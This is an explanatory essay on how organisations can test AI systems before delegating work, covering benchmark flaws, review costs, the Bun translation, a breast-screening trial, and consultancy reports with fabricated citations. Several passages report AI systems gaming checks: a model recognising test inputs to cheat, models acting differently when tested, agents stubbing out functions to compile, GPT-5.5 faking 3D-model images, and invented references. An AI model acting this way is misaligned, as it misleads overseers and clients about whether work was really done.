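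Consistency has also improved more slowly than accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. The newer models were much more accurate, but models that could solve a task still often failed on another attempt, even though the setting that controls random variation was set to zero wherever the supplier allowed it.

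Repeating a task won't expose every error, however. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can answer audit questions from hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Five systems tried 148 cases three times each. GPT-5.5 was right 71.8% of the time on average, but on all three attempts in only 63.5% of cases. It gave the same wrong answer three times in 13.5% of cases, and the range across the five systems was 13.5 to 20.9%. Most of the reference answers came from a majority vote of AI models, though clinicians agreed with 91% of a sample.

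The same is true of more recent models. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got a task right three times whenever it got it right once. On another group, 11 of 13 agents got no task right three times in a row. Agreement between runs is therefore a reason to trust that a system is consistent, but not that its answers are correct.

### Long tasks

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. Raising the success rate for each step to 99.9% raises the rate for the whole task to about 95%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that once steps are already reliable, small improvements greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

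Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. They sometimes correct their own mistakes, and one mistake can make the next more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), found that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human-equivalent work fitted one set of results well. He has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that combined results from many tasks cannot show whether the risk falls within a task. If some tasks are harder, agents fail on those early, and the remaining runs look safer even if the risk within each task never changes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, treats compounding errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off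 course.

Anyone deciding whether to delegate a long task should therefore test the whole task instead of multiplying figures for its steps. An agent that completes one 50-step task counts as one success, not fifty. Checking only the last few steps is also insufficient, because the original error may occur much earlier. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. An AI model did the labelling, so the exact figure is uncertain.

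### Rare, severe errors

An average error rate counts a misspelt name and a wrongly refused cancer claim equally. In *GDPval*, a study by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to grade the cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to a human professional's. The experts most often judged the work usable but weaker. About 3% of the losing pieces were catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. These failures made up less than 2% of all the work GPT-5 produced. At that rate, a pilot of 50 drafts has at least a 40% chance of containing none.

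Including severe errors in the average time lost per error helps a little. Suppose 97% of the insurer's errors waste ten hours each and 3% waste a thousand. The average error then wastes about 40 hours, the threshold falls from 0.85% to 0.21%, and the clean test grows from 352 drafts to about 1,420. But the answer now depends heavily on a guess about the rarest cases, and some harms, such as a patient's death, can't be measured in hours.

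Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would otherwise score well. They treat safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet. An organisation can do the same by listing the errors it could not tolerate and setting a limit for each.

Random testing can rarely show that a system meets such a limit. By the 3/n rule, it would take 30,000 drafts without a severe error to show that fewer than one in 10,000 contains one. The organisation will usually have to restrict what the system can do, by sending certain kinds of case straight to a person, capping the sums it can approve or making its actions reversible.

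### What review costs

Review takes a large share of the time that AI saves. A study by Patwardhan and colleagues used realistic assignments from 44 occupations. On the 220 assignments they analysed most closely, experienced professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work, and assessing a finished piece took 109 minutes. GPT-5 did the work about 90 times as fast as the professionals.

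The 90-fold speed-up excludes the time a person spends reviewing and redoing the model's work. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews each piece and redoes the failures from scratch, the speed-up falls to 1.12 times. Letting the model try repeatedly before the expert takes over raises it to 1.39 times. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of comparisons, reviewing one attempt and redoing the failures was slower than working without AI.

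These estimates are probably too pessimistic about repairs, since many of the losing pieces were usable and an expert could fix others without starting again. Lijo calculated that even if repairs took no time, GPT-5 could make this process at most about 3.6 times as fast, because review alone takes more than a quarter of the time needed to do the job by hand. The estimates are also too optimistic, because they assume that reviewers catch every error. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would win more often. But a better model cannot raise the speed limit much unless review gets shorter or some of the work can safely go unreviewed.

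A reviewer can safely skip some outputs only if there is a way to tell which ones are risky. Ahuja measured how much output a person still had to check to keep errors below 1%. When the tool gave only answers, the person had to check everything, because they had no basis for choosing what to skip. When the tool also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 combinations. Asking the tool to check its own work as well lowered the share to 44%, but it then took more than twice as long to run as the answer-only tool, and errors exceeded the limit slightly more often.

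Those confidence scores are more useful for some models than for others, and accuracy figures don't show which. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on the hospital audit questions from *CliniCARE-Bench*. Each system gave each answer a confidence score, and answers below a cut-off went to a clinician. The researchers chose each cut-off on 375 cases and tested it on another 375, requiring the lower end of the statistical margin, not just the average, to reach 76% accuracy.

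Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach the target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A buyer comparing accuracy would have rated the models about equal and might have chosen the one that needed a third more review work. Both are 2026 models that newer versions have already replaced.

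The exact gap depends on the target, since a system that uses only a few confidence values offers only a few cut-offs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician. Across the range of targets, only 46% of cut-offs that just reached the target on the first set of cases also reached it on the second. That rose to 95% when the researchers aimed five percentage points higher on the first set.

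All of these results also assume that clinicians get 90% of the cases sent to them right, a figure that Chatrath and colleagues did not measure. They calculated how far this figure could fall before each system missed the target. Sonnet 5 would still pass if clinicians were right 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need them to be right at least 80.5% of the time. The cases sent to clinicians are likely to be harder than average.

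## Judging whether the test resembles the job

If the insurer's manager had checked 4,000 summaries against their files instead of forty, she would have known fairly precisely how often the summaries were wrong, but not whether clerks who read only the summaries make the right decisions. A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still make the fact that decides the claim easy to miss. To learn whether the summaries lead to worse decisions, she would have had to give some clerks the summaries and others the full files, and compare their decisions.

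Researchers have measured this kind of mismatch most thoroughly in software. Automatic tests run in minutes, and most projects also have people who decide whether a change is good enough to use, so researchers can compare the test results with those people's decisions.

### Code that passes its tests and gets rejected

SWE-bench is a benchmark built in 2023 from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. An AI system gets a bug report or request, along with the code from before a programmer dealt with it, and writes a change without seeing the tests. To succeed, the change has to make a set of failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. In 2024 software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that looked fair. AI companies then routinely reported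 their scores on this selection, called SWE-bench Verified, when they released new models.

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, published a test of whether a score of 60% means that the system could handle 60% of the requests a real project receives. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues, and 265 of those changes had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted at the time. The two kinds were mixed together, and the maintainers did not know which were which.

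The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had already accepted them once. METR treated this as the noise in human judgement and divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 68%, so a model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. The automatic grader's pass rates were on average 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it. Even allowing for noise, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

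The adjustment is based on only 47 changes, so the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even with a baseline of 55%, the gap would be more than 15 points.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. The last group is the most worrying for anyone who relies on tests, because the tests were supposed to establish that the problem was fixed. The reasons varied between models. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, while GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. Quality matters because the maintainers have to maintain the code for years.

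METR does not claim to have found a limit on what AI can do. Each system had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automatic checks, and they could have recognised some of the human changes. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind today's best. METR also found signs that the gap was widening, but that result depends on which models are included.

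Nobody seems to have repeated the study on newer models. The closest thing is a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and listed the faults that would stop them from accepting a change for each task. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. These scores come from tests and AI graders applying the maintainers' criteria, so they don't show whether METR's gap has grown or shrunk.

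Some of the criteria are strict. In one task, Opus 4.8 had to move a program's warning messages into a new function. Its version printed the right messages in the right place, but it sent only the first line of each long warning through the new function. It failed because a later change to that function could separate the first line from the rest. Whether this fault matters depends on the job. A company that plans to use a script once could reasonably ignore it, but a bank that will maintain the code for ten years could not.

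### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, faulty tests or descriptions made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve. One problem's tests required a specific function name that was not in the description, so many correct solutions failed. These faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a system that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%.

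Some models had also been trained on the answers, because the problems come from public projects and the original repairs had ended up in training data. OpenAI got models from three companies to reproduce repairs or problem descriptions in detail. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Human reviewers' most common complaint, which applied to 9.4% of tasks, was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass.

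If benchmarks that went through this much expert review have so many faults, a test that somebody at the insurer puts together in an afternoon will have them too. Someone who knows the work should read samples of both the passes and the failures before anyone acts on the score. Most people read only the failures, so they never see the bad work that passed.

A maintainer's acceptance of a change doesn't prove that it works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 accepted AI-written changes meant to make programs faster. When the researchers measured the programs' speed, nine of the changes made no significant improvement or made the programs slower. The maintainers had judged the code by reading it, which doesn't reliably show how fast it runs.

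### Why scores and useful work come apart

The most common reason a test doesn't resemble the job is that it covers only part of what the owner wants. The insurer wants summaries that are accurate and complete, that put the decisive facts where a hurried clerk will see them, and that don't reveal one claimant's medical history to another. The manager checked accuracy and perhaps half of what completeness requires. Her result is no evidence of whether the summaries met the other requirements.

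Another cause is an agent writing both the work and the tests for it. Suppose the insurer asks for a program that flags claims filed more than 90 days after an accident, and the agent takes this to mean 90 working days. It writes the program that way and adds two tests. One checks that a claim filed after 100 calendar days is not flagged, and the other checks that a claim filed after 200 is. The program passes both, but the tests show only that it does what the agent intended, and the agent misunderstood the request.

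Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much protection an agent's own tests give. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 real Python projects. Agents worked through each chain in order, starting a fresh conversation for each request and building on the code left from the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents did not receive the results. On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time and 51% of the chains.

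That drop is less dramatic than it looks, since 95% multiplied by itself 20 times is only 36%. How the agents handled their mistakes is more informative. They declared a request finished once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of an error. After an error, the next request failed about twice as often as it did on sound code. When their earlier code had passed the hidden tests, agents built on it almost as well as on the human developers' code, so their weakness was in checking their work.

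A second AI reviewer did not solve this. When asked whether finished code was correct, the ten models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected about half of the correct code. But when the researchers told an agent only that its work had failed and gave it one chance to repair it, the share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59%. Many of the projects were small and AI models wrote the requests, so the exact figures may not carry over to a company's own software.

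Running tests on code that doesn't work is an easy way to catch useless ones. *SWE Atlas* (2026) runs an agent's tests on working code, then again after replacing the relevant part with an empty stand-in. The tests have to pass the first time and fail the second. FrontierCode requires an agent's tests to fail on the original, unrepaired code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests accompanying 17 of 28 accepted changes also passed on the unrepaired code, so they could not have shown that the repair worked.

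However, breaking the code on purpose won't expose a shared misunderstanding. An empty program flags nothing, so it would fail the agent's test with the 200-day claim, and the finished program would pass, as expected. Only a test written by someone who knows what the insurer meant would catch the mistake.

Systems also sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tried in the same environment. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they do at work. An organisation can reduce both risks by keeping its test cases private, feeding them through the same system as ordinary work, and checking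 the output as well as the score.

### Tasks that look alike

People naturally assume that a system that does one task well will do a similar one well. In the best-known experiment on this assumption, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group and gave some of them GPT-4, then the leading model.

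About half the consultants worked on developing and marketing a new kind of shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to show which brand was best, but details in the interviews changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, against 60 to 70% of those with it. A short training session on using GPT-4 did not help.

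Both are ordinary tasks for a consultant. A partner who had watched the shoe project succeed would have had little reason to worry about the task involving brands. Reading the reports wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because graders rated the AI users' recommendations as better written and argued even when the recommendations were wrong.

The experiment shows that such traps exist, but not how common they are, since the researchers went looking for one. It also used GPT-4, which is long out of date, and a current system might well notice the remarks in the interviews. But newer models can also do worse at everyday work than their results elsewhere suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including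 the two that top the group's own index of AI capabilities. One employer's tasks don't represent all office work, and Epoch's standard may be high, but any employer could run the same sort of trial.

### Letting the client judge

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing a whole job. It contains 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and product design. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the company Scale AI, explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that human evaluators compare each result with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

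When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 16.1%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An organisation that rejected AI for this sort of work in late 2025 was probably right, but that decision may no longer be correct.

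The test set-up changed along with the model. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, describes how a second agent played a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending the work back for correction. The budget for each project was up to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Because the 16% score reflects the model together with its tools, budget and instructions, a buyer who types the brief into an ordinary chat window should not expect the same result, though copying this arrangement can be expected to bring some of the benefit.

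The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI ones, which would have made the index much cheaper to run. It adjusted the AI evaluators until they agreed with people on older models' work. On newer models, the AI evaluators ranked the agents in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by about 2.5. In one design project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its 3D model, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. Organisations that use an AI grader should therefore compare it with human judgement again whenever they change the system it grades.

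Even a score of 41.3% is not enough for an employer to decide what to delegate. Nearly six projects in ten still fall short, and someone has to work out which. The score is also an average across many fields, so a firm that only wants data analysis needs the score for data analysis, preferably on its own clients' projects. The index counts a project as a failure whether it needs ten minutes of correction or has to be redone from scratch. A firm with a good editor may get most of its benefit from the projects that need only minor correction.

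### When a passed test is enough

In some jobs, a test can justify most of the confidence people place in it. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.) The translation took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

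Sumner had an unusually good set of tests. Bun's developers had already written about 60,000 automated tests, with well over a million individual checks, and these did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The new program was supposed to behave identically to the old one, so the old one defined the right answer. The agents did not choose what the tests checked, and Sumner confirmed that no tests had been deleted or skipped.

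He also started with just three of the 1,448 files and watched what the agents did. When he asked them to get every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form a computer can run, they replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. If compiling had been the only test, the program would have passed while doing very little. The full suite would have caught the empty functions because it checked what the program did.

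The new version passed every test on all six of the platforms Bun supports, and Sumner merged it into the main code on 14 May. Two days later, Jiacai Liu (2026) argued on a personal website that passing the tests did not validate the code. Liu wrote that a test suite checks known behaviour in known situations, but does not show how the program handles errors, extreme loads and several things happening at once. Liu also objected that Claude had both written and reviewed the code and that no person had read all of it.

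Liu was partly right. By July users and developers had found 19 faults that the translation had introduced. One appeared only in the version built for release, not in the one programmers use for debugging. Another cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects hit. Sumner had continued testing after the translation passed its tests. He released the new version as a preview first, and the team ran 11 rounds of security review and tested parts of the program with billions of automatically generated inputs. Anthropic put the new version into its own coding tool, Claude Code, in June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found traces of it in his installed copy.

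Nineteen known faults, all since repaired, is a good result for a program of that size, especially as the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. The test suite was good enough to justify replacing the code, but not releasing it to every user the same day. Most organisations that want to copy the project won't have its million checks, and if they ask the agent to write them first, the agent will again be testing its own understanding.

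Computer-checked proofs in mathematics come even closer to having a conclusive test. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. If the check succeeds, nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid, however long it is and whoever wrote it. This makes it safe to delegate the proof itself to a system that is often wrong, because the program rejects invalid proofs.

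The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement at the top. A person still has to check that this is the intended statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem that is fairly easy, because the statement takes one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. In other fields the statement may depend on pages of definitions, and a slip in any of them can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. In Lean, for example, three minus five equals zero in the counting numbers, because they have no negatives. Someone who forgets this may formalise and correctly prove the wrong claim. Contradictory conditions are another trap, because anything follows from them.

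For both Bun and a formal proof, someone outside the AI system defined what counted as correct before the work began, and a machine could check the result. Some office work is similar. If an agent converts customer records from one database to another, the organisation can compare every field. If an agent matches payments to invoices, the organisation can check that the totals agree. But no such check exists for whether a summary includes everything that matters.

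### Testing people and AI together

When people will use an AI system's output to make decisions, testing the system alone leaves out their effect on the result. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that tested radiologists and an AI system together. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, the AI system first estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones, and the system marked suspicious areas for them.

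Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results showed that they also had 44% less reading to do.

The trial could detect mistakes that everybody missed at screening, because the researchers counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next. An examination could have missed many of these. If radiologists had relaxed because the AI system marked an image as low risk, and had overlooked tumours they would otherwise have seen, those tumours would have appeared in this count. The AI group had 12% fewer such cancers. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the result is good evidence against a serious problem with overreliance. A study that ran the AI system on old images could not have provided this evidence, because no radiologist would have been acting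 on the system's advice.

This trial is about as close as a test gets to the job. It still covered only one country's screening programme, and the radiologists were specialists who could have read the images unaided. A hospital that gave the same system to less experienced staff, or cut the second reader for everyone, would be going beyond what the trial tested. The trial, which began enrolling women in 2021, also took so long that suppliers of general-purpose AI would have replaced their models many times before the results came out.

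### Choosing a test

An organisation can choose among several designs, which differ in cost and in the mistakes they can't reveal.

| Test | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Very little, if someone else has published the scores | Cases unlike the organisation's own, and answers the model saw in training |
| Replay of past cases | Staff time to prepare old cases and compare results | New kinds of case, and errors in the original decisions |
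| Parallel running | Doing the work twice, with no savings yet | How people behave once they depend on the output |
| Staged release | Real mistakes that affect some customers | Mistakes that nobody notices, or that surface after the next stage starts |
| Randomised trial | Large numbers, a long wait and a system that must stay the same | Rare harms, and small groups that do worse than average |

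A benchmark is useful for narrowing a list of suppliers. If one system scores 80% and another 30% on a test resembling the job, the insurer can probably skip trying the second. The insurer should not choose between systems based on a difference of two or three points, because even careful benchmarks contain many faulty questions.

Replay is usually the best next step, since most organisations have thousands of finished cases. The insurer could take a random sample of last year's claims, have the system summarise them, and ask clerks who had not seen them before to decide each claim from the summary. It must first remove everything that arrived after the original decision, because a later document, such as an appeal letter explaining what the first clerk overlooked, could make the system look better than it is. Where the new decision differs from the old one, an experienced person needs to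 read the file, because the old decision may be wrong. The insurer should also test a separate batch of difficult claims, with handwriting, scanned letters and photographs, and report those results separately, since adding hand-picked cases to the random sample would bias the estimate of the error rate.

In parallel running, clerks keep settling claims from the full files while others decide the same claims from summaries, and nobody acts on the second set of decisions. Unlike a test on archived claims, this includes the claims customers are sending now. It also exposes practical problems, such as files that arrive in pieces. But people who know that their decision doesn't count, or that a colleague is reading the whole file, may be more careless or more careful than they would be if theirs were the only decision. The insurer can limit the expense by having only one claim in ten decided twice.

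A staged release uses the system for real on a small share of the work. It costs less than parallel running because the work is done only once, and it shows how staff behave when they have only the summary. Managers tend to start with the simplest claims, which reduces the risk to customers but gives little evidence of how the system will handle the rest. The results will be a much better guide to later performance if managers choose the first group at random from the claims they eventually intend to hand over. They also need to audit some of the decisions, because a lack of customer complaints is weak evidence that the decisions are right, and to agree beforehand which results would stop the release.

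A randomised trial is the only one of these designs that can show fairly directly whether the new way of working causes better or worse decisions. Suppose 2% of the insurer's decisions are wrong now. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, the insurer would need about 3,800 claims in each group, or two and a half months of its entire intake. It would then have to wait for appeals or audit the decisions itself. That effort is reasonable if the system will help decide cancer claims for the next five years. For notes of internal meetings, say, where a mistake can be fixed with a short email, the insurer could stop after a replay of a few dozen recordings and start using the tool.

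## Recognising how delegated work fails in use

Whichever test the insurer chooses, staff will discover some mistakes only after the rollout, and they will find them sooner if they know what to look for. An AI system may invent the evidence for its work, or do damage with permissions it didn't need. It may also report a job as finished when part of it is missing, or make a mistake in its third step and base the next fifty on it. In many of the best-known cases, an outsider with no duty to check the work noticed the problem.

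### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a 237-page report by Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm. It was paying Deloitte A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, for example by pausing their payments. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report mentioned a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press (2025) that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. The *Australian Financial Review* first reported the story in late August.

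In its worst error, Deloitte quoted a Federal Court judge on who must prove that a welfare recipient owes a debt, using words the judge never wrote (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Deloitte's report attributed the words to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judgment, which don't exist, and misspelt the judge's name. Rudge thought this error more serious than the false academic references because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

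A corrected version appeared on the department's website on 3 October. It omitted the quotation, a dozen references to two reports that Crawford never wrote, and two references to a non-existent report attributed to a professor at Lund University in Sweden. In a new passage in the methodology, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for what it called "traceability and documentation gaps". The department had licensed and hosted the tool.

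Deloitte admitted that it had used AI and, according to the department, confirmed that some references were wrong. It did not say that AI had caused the errors, and did not respond when the Associated Press asked. An unnamed source told Tadros and Karp that an internal review had linked the problems to human error and had reached no conclusion about AI tools. AI and human error could both have contributed, since someone who pastes an AI-invented reference into a report without looking it up has made a human error.

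Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. According to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), officials told a Senate hearing that this came to A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. The Greens wanted the whole fee back. The officials also said they had learned of the errors from the media.

People still disagree about whether the report's findings hold after Deloitte's corrections. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes a note in which Deloitte wrote that the corrections "in no way impact or affect" the report's content, findings or recommendations. The department agreed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI system had done the core analysis.

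Deloitte's disclosure doesn't establish that last point, because "traceability and documentation gaps" could mean matching up paperwork or something much closer to the main analysis. A finding can also be true even if the report is unreliable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had separately found that some welfare penalties were unlawful. The Greens used Deloitte's findings to call for an end to payment suspensions in the same press release that demanded a full refund.

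But Deloitte's assurance calls the references into question. Deloitte removed more than a dozen of them, and a supposed quotation from a judge, without changing any recommendation. If the recommendations had depended on that material, some of them should have changed. Otherwise, the references were there for show, and no reader could have used them to check the argument. Rudge called them "tokens of legitimacy". A client in this position should check what evidence remains for each finding.

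### The consultancy reports that followed

In November 2025 the *Independent*, a Canadian news outlet, found made-up research in another Deloitte report, a 526-page health staffing plan that had cost the province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly C$1.6 million. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), the plan drew on non-existent papers for its cost-effectiveness analyses. One listed the nursing researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy and six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte Canada said it had not written the report with AI but had "selectively used" it to support a small number of citations. It stood by its recommendations. That position is harder to accept here than in Australia, because a cost estimate taken from a non-existent paper has to be replaced or supported by a real source.

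GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, uncovered most of the later cases. It has an interest in finding them, although the *Financial Times* verified several of its findings. In May 2026 it examined a report on loyalty schemes by EY Canada and found that 16 of the 27 citations were to sources that did not exist, as Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* describes. EY withdrew the report.

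The next month GPTZero examined a KPMG report on how companies use AI agents. KPMG said in the report that the bank UBS, Swiss Federal Railways, London's transport authority and the health service in Greater Manchester were using such agents. All four disputed what KPMG said about them, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. KPMG took the report down while reviewing how it had been produced.

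GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checks each of the KPMG report's 45 citations. Only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 seemed to match a real source but had a reworded title or some other false detail, and 12 were too vague to trace. Of the 33 sources GPTZero could trace, 12 supported the claims attached to them, seven partly supported them and 14 did not. In one case, the "agents" in the source were people. In another, KPMG cited a press release about a Japanese railway as evidence for the railway's AI agents, but the release was from 2019, years before such agents were on sale.

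Only one of the five accurately cited sources fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the badly cited ones. Software that checks only whether a source exists would therefore have passed four citations that needed correcting and flagged 11 that needed little more than the right title.

GPTZero found a similar mixture in four reports by PwC Middle East. It counted only four fabricated citations, including one to a study of air quality in Riyadh that it could not find, but many claims that the cited pages did not support. One report stated that China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but the cited source gave 3.58 million. GPTZero thinks the larger figure came from data on cars sold. Another report claimed that four governments were using a PwC product called Citizen Pulse, but none of the cited sources supported this. PwC said it was "updating a limited number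 of supporting citations", according to International Accounting Bulletin's *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*.

The allegations against Accenture are the least settled. In November 2026 GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers. Accenture had co-published only one of these, a report on farming policy in which GPTZero flagged 15 of 89 citations. Its researchers had posted the other two themselves. Accenture said that it had found human error in the farming report and "no evidence" that AI was to blame, but would not explain how it reached that conclusion. Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) warns, despite its headline, that not all 31 have been proven fake, because GPTZero also flags real publications cited with the wrong title, date or author. People made mistakes like these before generative AI existed, and some reference software still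 makes them.

### How false sources get through

A language model writes a citation the way it writes anything else, by producing text that is likely to come next. Citations follow strict patterns, so the result usually looks right, with a real scholar's name, a believable title and a journal that exists. A search tool helps, but the model can still cite a real page for a claim the page doesn't contain.

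Proofreading misses fabricated references because nothing on the page looks wrong. Rudge caught the false book because he knew Crawford's work, and most readers of a welfare report don't. Expert reviewers can miss such references too if they read only the argument. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, describes a GPTZero report of more than 100 fabricated citations in papers that had been through the conference's review. Deloitte already told its clients that people should always review AI output, as Tadros and Karp point out, but someone can follow an instruction to review a report without opening its sources.

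Opening the cited sources would have caught nearly all of these errors. Checking Accenture's 89 citations at five minutes each would have taken about seven and a half hours. Even a small sample would probably have stopped the worst reports. Three random citations from EY's 27 would have had a 94% chance of including at least one to a source that didn't exist. Ten from the Accenture report would have had an 86% chance of including at least one that GPTZero flagged. Sampling is much less likely to catch the problem when a report has only one or two false sources, so quotations from a court and figures that a recommendation depends on always need checking.

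A reader can sometimes find an error without opening a source. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* describes a contradiction within an EY report. The summary valued all loyalty points at more than US$200 billion and put the unused share at 30 to 50%, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than US$200 billion. KPMG wrote in its report that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, but the figure in its own survey, published the same month, was 71%. KPMG could also have checked a claim about UBS with the bank before publishing it.

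A false claim also gets harder to catch once other people repeat it. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had reused figures from KPMG's report, and ChatGPT and Gemini were citing them, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. Someone checking the claim later might find several sources that agree because they all copied the same mistake.

### Fabricated cases in court

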